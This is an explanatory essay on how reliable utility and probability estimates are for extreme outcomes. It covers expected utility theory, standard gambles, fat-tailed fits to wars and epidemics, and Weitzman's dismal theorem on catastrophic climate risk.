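# How reliable are utility estimates for extreme outcomes?

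## What is a utility number, and how is one estimated?

In decision theory and economics, the utility of an outcome is a number that represents how good or bad the outcome is for an agent, or how strongly the agent prefers it. The agent is usually a person, though it can also be a firm or a government. Utilities matter most when nobody knows in advance what a choice will lead to. A widely used rule for such cases is to list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the largest total. Decision theorists call that total the option's expected utility. For an option A,

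EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The rule requires a utility for every possible outcome, including some far outside ordinary experience, such as financial ruin, a disabling injury or a war. People know a good deal about mild outcomes such as headaches and missed trains, so the usual method is to estimate utilities for those and extrapolate to severe ones. How far to trust the result depends first on what kind of number a utility is.

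### Why a ranking is not enough

Utility differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, an example cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 for it but a pauper cannot, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

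Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians who followed him took utility to be an amount of pleasure or happiness, and economists long thought of it in a similar way. The economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure such amounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he argued that social scientists should therefore keep to rankings. Ordinal utility gives only a ranking, so any set of numbers will do as long as better outcomes get higher ones. Cardinal utility also lets us compare the sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes.

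A ranking of outcomes is enough for choosing between certainties, but not when the outcomes depend on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The two utility scales below rank her three outcomes in the same order.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, with nothing to carry | 10 | 8 |
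| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

On the first scale she should take the umbrella, and on the second she should leave it. Leaving it is better when 0.4 times the gap between the best and middle outcomes exceeds 0.6 times the gap between the middle and worst outcomes, which means the upper gap must be more than 1.5 times the lower one. The two gaps are equal on the first scale, while on the second the upper gap is twice the lower. Her decision therefore depends on a ratio of differences in utility, which can't be determined from a ranking. Similarly, when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, it is not enough to know that it ranks last without knowing how far below the others it lies.

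### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the ratio from preferences between gambles, without measuring pleasure directly. Their theorem assumes an agent who can compare gambles as well as sure outcomes, and whose preferences satisfy certain axioms (four in the modern version).

Completeness means that for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain. The fourth axiom, independence, concerns gambles that share a part. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains it with a coin. Suppose the agent gets a fixed prize if the coin lands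 tails, and must choose before the toss which of two lotteries she gets if it lands heads. Her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so she should choose the same lottery she would choose if there were no coin.

For an agent who meets these conditions, the theorem guarantees that one can assign a number to every outcome so that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The numbers are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If U represents her preferences, the only other assignments that do are those of the form a × U + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero and the size of a degree. It therefore means nothing to call 20 °C "twice as hot" as 10 °C, but a rise in temperature that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

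A sketch of the proof for a finite list of outcomes starts by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, and that p is the outcome's utility. By independence, each prize in a lottery can be replaced with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the sum of each prize's probability times its p, which is the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

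*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) wrote out the existence and uniqueness of the utility function for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs step by step, so the mathematics is secure. But the continuity axiom has a consequence for extreme outcomes. Suppose C is a catastrophe, B is an ordinary evening, and A is the same evening with a slightly better dinner. An agent who satisfies the axiom must accept some chance of C, however tiny, to get A instead of B. This may be less odd than it sounds, since most people accept a small risk of dying when they drive to a restaurant. Still, the theorem takes this willingness to risk catastrophe as a premise.

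The theorem also assumes that an agent satisfies the axioms, and experimenters have found many people who break them. Even if an agent does satisfy them, the theorem does not show that she has quantities of utility in her head. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg compare the case to a bank machine, which we can represent as a tireless human teller even though it is a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and that his beliefs and desires are then replaced by Moriarty's while his preferences between options stay the same. The theorem still yields the same numbers for him, but they no longer describe his state of mind.

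Defenders of the theorem can reply that having a utility is the same thing as having the corresponding preferences, so there is no further fact to get wrong. This reply is coherent, but it implies that a person with no settled preferences about gambles on catastrophe has no utility for catastrophe, and that even a careful estimator would have nothing to discover.

### What people choose and what they feel

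The word "utility" has two meanings in current use, which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) named decision utility and experienced utility in *Back to Bentham*. Decision utility is the weight of an outcome in a decision, and researchers infer it from choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels. Economists had mostly ignored experienced utility because they believed that nobody could observe it, and that choices would reveal it anyway, since rational people who want pleasant experiences choose them.

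Kahneman and colleagues rejected both arguments and illustrated the gap between decision utility and experience with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but he forgets it by the next morning. He is indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utilities are equal even though his experiences of them differ greatly.

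People with normal memories can show a similar gap. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients it was less painful than what came just before. The patients given the extra minute had more discomfort in total but rated the procedure better afterwards. Someone who chooses between treatments based on such memories may choose the one that hurts more. So when someone assigns a number to a terrible outcome, we need to ask whether it represents how bad the outcome would feel or what the person would give up to avoid it.

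### Measuring with gambles

The standard gamble is the most direct way to measure decision utility, and it follows the proof of the theorem almost line by line. Suppose a music lover can have a seat at the back of a concert hall for certain, or can enter a draw that gives her a front-row seat with probability p and no seat otherwise. She enters the draw if p is 0.95 but keeps the back seat if p is 0.5. An interviewer varies p until she is indifferent between the two options, say at 0.75. If we assign the front row a utility of 1 and no seat a utility of 0, the back seat has a utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

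Health economists ask the same question with higher stakes. *Standard gamble* (YHEC, 2016), a short guide from a health-economics consultancy, describes a choice between living in an imperfect state of health for a number of years and taking a gamble that leads to either full health for the same period or immediate death. If the respondent is indifferent when the chance of survival is 75%, the health state has a utility of 0.75, and ten years in it count as 7.5 years of full health. The method assumes that respondents understand complex probabilities and don't value certainty for its own sake. A respondent who does value it will demand a higher chance of survival before she gambles, and the interviewer will record her health state as better than she thinks it is.

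A series of such questions can trace out a whole curve. Machina describes a procedure for money that assigns a utility of 0 to nothing and 1 to some large sum M. The person then names the sure amount they find as good as an even chance of M or nothing, and that amount gets a utility of one half. Further even-chance gambles between the amounts already found give the points for one quarter, three quarters, and so on, as finely as needed, but always between nothing and M.

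To estimate a utility outside the anchors, an analyst has to extrapolate by fitting a curve to the observed points and extending it beyond them. Suppose M is $1,000 and a respondent's answers put a utility of one quarter at $170, one half at $400 and three quarters at $675. A power curve, with utility proportional to the sum raised to the power 0.757, fits these answers to within about $10. An exponential curve, which flattens out towards a ceiling, fits them to within about $14. Few people answer consistently enough for such a small difference to show which curve is right. But at $100,000, the power curve gives a utility of about 33, roughly 18 times the exponential curve's 1.8.

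Decisions about rare disasters rely on that stretch of the curve. Machina considers replacing one large planned nuclear power plant with two smaller ones at separate sites. This roughly doubles the chance of an accident but may reduce the damage if one occurs. The better choice depends on how much worse a large accident would be than a small one.

### A terrible outcome and a headache

The arithmetic of a single medical decision shows how much can hang on such a number. Suppose a treatment carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a terrible outcome, and the patient and her doctor judge this outcome to be somewhere between 100 and 100,000 times as bad as a headache. Put the zero at "no ill effects" and let one headache be the unit of disutility, which is utility with its sign reversed. The risk then adds to the treatment's expected disutility

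- at the low end, 1/10,000 × 100 = 0.01 headaches;
- at the high end, 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 headaches.

Suppose also that the treatment's only benefit is to spare the patient a headache she would otherwise certainly have. At the low end of the range, the expected harm is a hundredth of the benefit and she should take the treatment, but at the high end it is ten times the benefit and she should refuse. The two are equal if the terrible outcome is 10,000 times as bad as a headache. That threshold is well inside the range, and nobody has measured which side of it the outcome falls on.

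A standard gamble could in principle measure how much worse the terrible outcome is than a headache. The doctor would ask the patient for the highest chance of the terrible outcome she would accept to avoid one certain headache. An answer of 1 in 100 would mean the outcome is 100 times as bad as the headache, and 1 in 100,000 would mean it is 100,000 times as bad. But the patient would have to tell such chances apart, which she has probably never had reason to do, and YHEC's caution about complex probabilities applies especially to such a question.

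The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also an estimate. The risk enters the decision as a probability multiplied by a utility, and either number can be wrong.

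## Why do a few observations say so little about rare disasters?

Suppose the doctor's figure of 1 in 10,000 is based on the records of 1,000 patients who had the treatment, none of whom suffered the terrible outcome. The absence of cases limits how large the probability can plausibly be, but does not show that it is zero.

### Events that nobody has seen yet

If each patient independently runs a risk p of harm, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this chance is about e^−3, or 5%, and at any higher risk it is smaller. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as an upper 95% confidence bound on the risk when none of n patients has been harmed, and call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors and surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

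After 1,000 patients the bound is 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the doctor's figure. She would need 30,000 patients without a case to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Records of natural and political disasters usually contain far fewer observations. If the sea has not come over a town's wall in 100 years, the bound on the yearly chance of a flood is 3%. At a steady 3% a year, about one century in twenty would pass without a flood. The rule also assumes that the risk stayed the same, so the bound may not hold if the wall has been crumbling.

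*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts err on the safe side by using the bound as the probability, the pessimism compounds as they combine several bounds. Suppose a plant could have ten independent kinds of accident and has had none of them in 100 years. If we give each kind a yearly chance of 3%, the chance of at least one accident in a year comes to 26%. But if we apply the rule of three directly to the 100 years without an accident of any kind, the bound is 3%.

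A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the record came in, and updating it. With no events in the record, the prior has a large influence on the result. A uniform prior, under which all values of p are equally plausible, gives an average estimate of 1/102, or about 1%, after 100 quiet years. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice for assuming as little as possible, gives about 0.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends forming the prior from what is known about similar cases and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into the decision instead of a cautious bound, which is good advice when such cases exist.

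### From how often to how large

Disasters also vary in size, and each size needs its own probability. *Modelling Under Risk and Uncertainty*, a textbook on risk analysis, says that n observations alone only allow estimates of probabilities down to about 1/n. With 50 years of a river's highest yearly flows, nobody can estimate the 1,000-year flood without assuming some curve for the flows and extending it beyond the data.

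A great deal depends on the curve's tail, the part that covers rare, extreme values. Human heights have a thin tail, so very tall people quickly become very rare. A fat tail falls more slowly than an exponential curve, and the best-known example is a power law. Under a power law, the probability that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α for x ≥ u,

where u is the threshold at which the tail begins and α is the exponent. Each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by the same factor, 10^α, however large the event already is. A smaller exponent therefore means a fatter tail. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be only 17 centimetres tall.

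Suppose an analyst has 50 losses above the threshold u and estimates an exponent α of 1.5. The standard method divides each loss by u, averages the logarithms of these ratios and inverts the average. The standard error is about α/√n, which here is 1.5/√50, or 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.08 to 1.92. The mean loss is α × u/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The table compares the two ends of the interval with the estimate.

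| Exponent | Mean loss | Chance that a loss exceeds 10u | Chance that a loss exceeds 1,000u | Share of the mean due to losses above 1,000u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.084 | 12.9u | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,800 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 3u | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.916 | 2.1u | 1 in 82 | 1 in 560,000 | 0.2% |

At ten times the threshold, the two ends of the interval give probabilities that differ by a factor of 7. At 1,000 times the threshold, they differ by a factor of about 300, because the error in the exponent multiplies the ratio by about 7 with every tenfold step.

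The last column shows why the mean is so uncertain. If the true exponent is 1.084, more than half of the expected loss comes from events larger than 1,000u, but a sample of 50 has less than a 3% chance of containing one. The sample average will usually be well below the true mean, and nothing in the sample will look odd. All these figures assume that the tail is a power law.

### Two curves that agree where it is easy to check

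The economist Martin Weitzman (2011), in *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrated the choice of curve with climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He fitted a curve with a power-law tail and a normal curve to the same two judgments, a 50% chance that the sensitivity is at least 3 °C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5 °C.

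| Climate sensitivity of at least | Power law | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 °C | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 °C | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 8 °C | 0.027 | 0.0003 |
| 10 °C | 0.014 | 7 in 10 million |
| 12 °C | 0.008 | 3 in 10 billion |

Weitzman's slide lists 0.003 for the normal curve at 8 °C, but his formula gives 0.0003, so the slide probably contains a misprint. The other values agree with his formulas. At 12 °C, the outcome is about 30 million times as probable under the power law as under the normal curve.

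The two curves also give different forecasts of extreme warming. Weitzman estimates that if greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 5 °C of warming would be 15% on one curve and 14% on the other. The chance of at least 10 °C would be 1.9% on the first and about 1 in 100,000 on the second. He matched the curves to the 2007 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of how much the choice of curve matters than as current climate science.

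More data would help less here than with floods. The climate has only one sensitivity, and the curves show scientists' uncertainty about its value. Better evidence can narrow the range, but scientists can't collect a sample of sensitivities and count how many exceed 10 °C. Weitzman said in the same lecture that nobody knows how fat the relevant tail is.

### What extreme value theory justifies

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for this kind of extrapolation. It does for the largest observations roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. It shows that very different distributions become similar far enough into their tails, so an analyst can study the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution.

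*Spatial extreme value analysis to project extremes of large-scale indicators* describes its two standard forms. One concerns the largest value in each long block of time, such as the highest daily value in each year. The other concerns the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold, and all but one of the studies of deaths below use it in some form. For a large class of distributions, as the threshold rises, the chance that an observation exceeds it by more than w approaches

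(1 + ξ × w/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale parameter and ξ is the shape parameter, which determines the kind of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail eventually follows a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value.

This justifies dropping the smaller observations, which may have different causes and would otherwise dominate the fit. Dutch engineers used the theory to decide how high to build their dykes, a problem for which the average sea level is of little use. But the theory doesn't specify the value of ξ, and both of Weitzman's curves are consistent with the theory. His power law has a ξ of about 0.34, and for a normal curve ξ approaches zero. The analyst still has to estimate ξ from the few observations above the threshold, with the same kind of error as in the example of the 50 losses.

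The theorem also describes only the limit as the threshold rises, so no particular threshold is guaranteed to be high enough for the formula to hold closely, and raising the threshold leaves fewer observations to fit. The standard theory assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. That is a reasonable approximation for storm surges on one coast over a few decades, but less so for two thousand years of wars.

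### Deaths in wars

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) nevertheless applied the theory to 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled each death toll up to the present world population, so a war that killed a tenth of humanity counts as 720 million deaths. They then fitted the tail above 145,000 deaths on this scale. Their ξ of 1.59 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.63. Taken literally, an exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive.

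Cirillo and Taleb solved this by stretching the scale. With L for the threshold and H for the world population of 7.2 billion, they replaced each death toll y by

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

Stretching the values hardly changes a toll of 70 million, but it raises a toll of half of humanity to about 5 billion and makes the death of everyone infinite. They fitted the tail to the stretched values, converted the fitted curve back, and computed its mean. They call this the "shadow mean" because it can't be seen directly in the data. It was 37 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, about twice the recorded average of 18 million. With other thresholds, it was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average.

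With an exponent of 0.63 and a ceiling of 7.2 billion, roughly 60% of this shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any in the record. The deadliest recorded conflict by that measure, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19%.

The death tolls are also uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million. To test how much this matters, Cirillo and Taleb drew tolls at random between the lowest and highest estimates and deleted up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold. The exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the samples with deletions. This is reassuring about random errors, but the test would not detect a mistake that affects the whole record, such as scaling by population in the wrong way. Clauset objects to scaling by population because it implies that a larger population in Canada would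 make a war in Yemen deadlier. Without the scaling, the shadow mean was still at least 1.6 times the sample mean.

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examined whether large wars between states have become less likely since 1945. Clauset used a smaller but more uniform record, which covers battle deaths in 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. His 2019 chapter sets out the method. He fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths and got an exponent of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. (He prints 1.53 because the exponent is higher by one in his form of the power law.) A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the intervals between wars were consistent with a constant rate.

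Clauset used this model to calculate a 43% chance of at least one war in 100 years with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million. That estimate is very imprecise because the exponent is uncertain. Using his rate of new wars and the share of them above the threshold, the chance is about 74% if the exponent is 0.39 and about 15% if it is 0.67, the two ends of its 95% interval.

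The relative quiet since 1945 is too short to show that the risk of large wars has fallen. Only five wars between 1940 and 2003 had more than 26,625 battle deaths, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them contained a spell at least as long and as quiet. He estimated that the quiet would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant. The risk may still have fallen. Political scientists have proposed good reasons for a decline, including alliances, trade and the spread of democracy, and 95 wars are too few to detect anything but a drastic change.

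### Deaths in epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people each. Only 25 exceeded their threshold of 200,000 deaths. The fitted ξ was 1.62, and the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. The standard error of ξ was 0.52, which gives a 95% interval for the exponent of about 0.4 to 1.7. The mean may therefore be finite even without a ceiling on deaths. Cirillo and Taleb concede this in a footnote but prefer the infinite mean based on their graphs.

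One of these graphs plots the largest death toll as a share of all deaths recorded so far. If the mean is finite, this share should shrink towards zero as the record grows. It has not, and the Black Death still accounts for nearly two fifths of all the deaths in the data.

Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and showed that this behaviour can have another cause. He fitted a log-normal distribution, under which the logarithms of the tolls follow a normal curve. Its tail is fat in that it falls more slowly than an exponential, but it eventually falls faster than any power law, and its mean is finite. When Corral drew artificial sets of 72 epidemics from this distribution, their graphs were indistinguishable from those of the real epidemics. With so few observations, the share of the largest toll had not shrunk to zero in the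 artificial data either.

The estimated exponent also rose with the threshold, though under a true power law it should stay about the same. Corral found 0.34 with a threshold of about 33,000 deaths, 0.45 with 360,000, and more than 1 with the highest thresholds. A log-normal distribution produces this kind of rise. The rise is easy to miss because the usual estimator, the one in the example of the 50 losses, assumes a power law and gives a positive exponent for any data.

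Corral did not rule out the power law, which fits as well as the log-normal above 360,000 deaths. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In a simple model of contagion where each infected person infects one other on average, death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Epidemics may stay close to that average if societies take stronger measures whenever deaths rise. But Corral calls the model highly idealised, and other patterns of contagion lead to other exponents.

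The historical record has gaps that matter for either curve. The Black Death is the only epidemic it contains between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and 1485, and Corral lists ten missing epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb tested their results by deleting epidemics at random, but this cannot make up for epidemics that chroniclers did not record, most of which were probably smaller.

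In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used data that start later and include more epidemics than Cirillo and Taleb's. The data cover 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with usable death tolls. They measured deaths per year as a share of the world population and found an exponent of 0.71. Unlike Cirillo and Taleb, they let the number of outbreaks vary over time. At the 2000–2019 rate of outbreaks, an epidemic as intense as the 1918–20 influenza would occur every 877 years on average (95% interval 730 to 1,081). If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible because of environmental change, the average gap would fall to 292 years.

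These intervals look narrow for an event that has happened once. Marani and colleagues obtained them by randomly varying each historical death toll by up to 50%, so they don't account for errors in the method. A conventional model with a constant rate of outbreaks gave 235 years. The original abstract, later corrected, gave 400 years with an interval of 332 to 489. The original and corrected intervals each exclude the other's estimate, and both exclude 235 years.

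### Events larger than any on record

A good reason to extend the curve past the largest known event is that averaging past disasters treats anything worse as impossible. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that estimating the tail's exponent and deriving the mean from it is better, since the exponent is less noisy than a sample average. This is true if the tail keeps the same shape for events of every size, but the observations can test that only up to the largest event recorded.

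The causes of very large events may also have changed. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have killed anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere. Records of ancient wars would then understate how deadly a modern war could be. Corral expects the opposite bias for epidemics, because medieval societies had much weaker means of stopping a disease.

In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral asked how many deaths to expect in the end, stressing that this was only a mathematical exercise. The 18 past epidemics that killed at least a million people give an average of 21 million. The log-normal curve fitted to all 72 epidemics in the data gives 109 million. A power law with an exponent below 1 gives an infinite number unless the analyst caps the death toll, and the answer then depends on the cap and how the curve approaches it.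 Corral concluded that such results may depend more on the model's assumptions than on the data. He added that choosing the log-normal is no reason for complacency, since its tail also carries enormous risks.

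## What happens when an uncertain tail meets a steep utility function?

Expected utility can give each additional loss more weight than the one before, whereas an average death toll counts every death equally. In the utility functions economists usually choose, the marginal utility of consumption (the utility of one more unit) rises as consumption falls. The worst disasters therefore get the largest weights, and their probabilities are also the least certain. Weitzman (2009) combined these two facts in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, in what he called the dismal theorem. Under its conditions, expected marginal utility is infinite however much data there is.

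### The derivation

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting any damage from climate change. Utility is a power function of consumption,

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η),

so marginal utility is C^(−η). The exponent η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how sharply the curve bends in response to proportional changes in consumption. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value. Halving consumption then multiplies marginal utility by 4, and a fall to 1% of today's level multiplies it by 10,000.

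The logarithm of future consumption, Y = ln C, is uncertain. Marginal utility is C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηY), so expected marginal utility is the average of e^(−ηY) over all possible values of Y. Multiplied by a discount factor, this average is how much present consumption people should give up per unit of a small, certain increase in future consumption.

Suppose first that Y follows a normal curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The average is then

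exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

With η = 2 and μ = 0, this is 1.65 if s is 0.5, 7.4 if s is 1, and about 66 million if s is 3. It grows very fast with the spread but is finite.

Now suppose that s is unknown and analysts have to infer it from n independent observations of Y, which Weitzman thinks of loosely as the findings of n studies. The plainest version of his argument is in an earlier working paper, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007), and has three steps.

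1. The analysts start from a prior for s proportional to 1/s, which favours no particular unit of measurement. Each observation multiplies the plausibility of a very large s by a factor that shrinks like 1/s. After n observations, the probability density of s therefore falls like 1/s^(n+1).
2. To forecast Y, they average the normal curves for all values of s, weighted by this density. The result is a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom. It resembles a normal curve in the middle, but its density far below the mean falls only as a power of the distance, |y − μ|^(−(n+1)).
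3. They multiply this density by e^(−ηy) and add up the products. As y falls towards minus infinity, the exponential grows faster than any power shrinks, so the sum is infinite.

More data raises n and makes the tail fall more steeply, but it still falls only as a power of s. Doubling s always divides its density by 2^(n+1), but when η = 2, it also raises exp(2s²) to the fourth power. The sum is finite only if something besides the data rules out very large values of s, or makes their probability fall faster than exp(2s²) grows.

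### Where the infinity comes from

The infinity can come from levels of consumption that are too low to be meaningful. Suppose η is 2, the observations have a standard deviation of 0.5, and μ is 0. The table shows the expected marginal utility if we hold marginal utility constant once consumption falls below a chosen fraction of today's level.

| Observations | Constant below 1% | Constant below 0.1% | Constant below one millionth |
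|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 33 | about 720,000 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 75 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Spread known exactly | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

With 50 observations, the contributions to the sum shrink as consumption falls, and start to grow only when it reaches about a hundred-billionth of today's level. Someone who now spends $20,000 a year would then be living on less than a thousandth of a cent a year. With five observations, the contributions start to grow when consumption is at 8% of today's level, so the tail matters for losses that people could survive.

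With any fixed cut-off, enough data brings the result close to what it would be if the spread were known, but however much data we have, a low enough cut-off makes the result as large as we like. We have to judge whether climate change is closer to the top row or the third, because n stands for everything we have learned from experience about extreme outcomes. Weitzman thinks we know much less about extreme climate outcomes than about asteroids, whose orbits astronomers can track.

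### What is proved and what is assumed

The full theorem also covers distributions other than the normal, such as the uniform. A uniform distribution has a worst possible outcome when its spread is known, but not when the spread is unknown. The prior can be 1/s^k for any k, and the utility function can be any whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number.

Parts of this were known before Weitzman, who credits Michael Schwarz's 1999 dissertation for the power-law tail and a 2001 note by the econometrician John Geweke for the example with the normal curve. Nordhaus (2010) summarises Geweke's finding in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. If consumption is log-normal with a known mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every η. If people have to learn the mean and variance from data, it is minus infinity unless η is exactly 1. Geweke called expected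 utility "fragile" because a small change in the distribution or the prior can decide whether it exists. Weitzman generalised the result and applied it to catastrophes.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but nobody has proved that the assumptions describe the world. One assumption is that the utility curve keeps its shape down to zero consumption. Another is that uncertainty about future consumption takes the form of an unknown scale, with a prior that leaves every scale possible.

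*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) questions the prior. If we measure the positions of objects, ignorance should look the same in metres and in feet, which is a good argument for 1/s. Millner sees no similar argument for consumption growth. He adds that another standard method for representing ignorance gives an exponential prior, which he says leads to a thin-tailed forecast. But if Y is normal for a given s, an exponential prior does not fall fast enough, because exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than the prior shrinks. The prior would have to fall about as fast as a normal curve, and the result would then depend on exactly how fast.

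### A value for survival

Weitzman gets a finite answer by choosing a level of consumption, D, at which people die. Death has a utility of zero, so with η = 2 the utility of consuming C is 1/D − 1/C when C is above D. Below D, he holds marginal utility constant, as in the table above.

He chooses D using the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption against small risks of death. In his model this rate, λ, is the utility of being alive at today's consumption divided by today's marginal utility. With η = 2, λ = 1/D − 1, so D = 1/(1 + λ). Estimates for individuals put λ at roughly 100 times yearly consumption, which makes D about 1% of today's level. But the λ in the theorem has to represent the loss of civilisation, or even of life on Earth, and may be much higher. In the theorem's final form, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does.

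In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and a catastrophe that ends all life has a probability of 0.5%, so people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. We can't tell from climate records which λ is right, and Weitzman hopes for accuracy to within a factor of ten at best. He calls his method ad hoc and defends it only as better than the alternatives.

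He asks economists to admit how much their results depend on such choices and to include losses of at least 99% of consumption in their simulations. He does not conclude that society should spend nearly everything on preventing climate change.

### The climate figures of 2009

Weitzman took his probabilities from 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had cited in 2007. On average, the studies gave a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7 °C, and he used their upper tails to estimate a 1% chance that it exceeds 10 °C.

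Weitzman then allowed for the carbon dioxide and methane that warming might release from soils and permafrost. In a standard formula, climate sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks. A sensitivity of 7 °C means g is about 0.83. Adding 0.067 for the releases, an estimate from another study, raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded these to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and called the figures "unbelievably crude". Two years earlier, he had left out the releases and used a 5% chance of more than 6 °C and a 2% chance of more than 8 °C.

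Nordhaus objects to averaging the studies' 95th percentiles. He imagines one estimate from 10 observations and another from 10,000. Their 95th percentiles are about 0.70 and 0.02, which average 0.36, but pooling all the observations gives a 95th percentile of about 0.02. Averaging would be right only if all the studies used the same data. The climate studies probably fall between using separate data and using identical data, because many rely on the same records. Nordhaus also notes that Weitzman did not consider how long the releases from soils would take.

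The estimates have since narrowed. In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. Its 2021 assessment gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of a value above 5 °C. Weitzman's figures are therefore out of date for climate sensitivity in the usual sense, though the new ranges do not include the extra releases of carbon.

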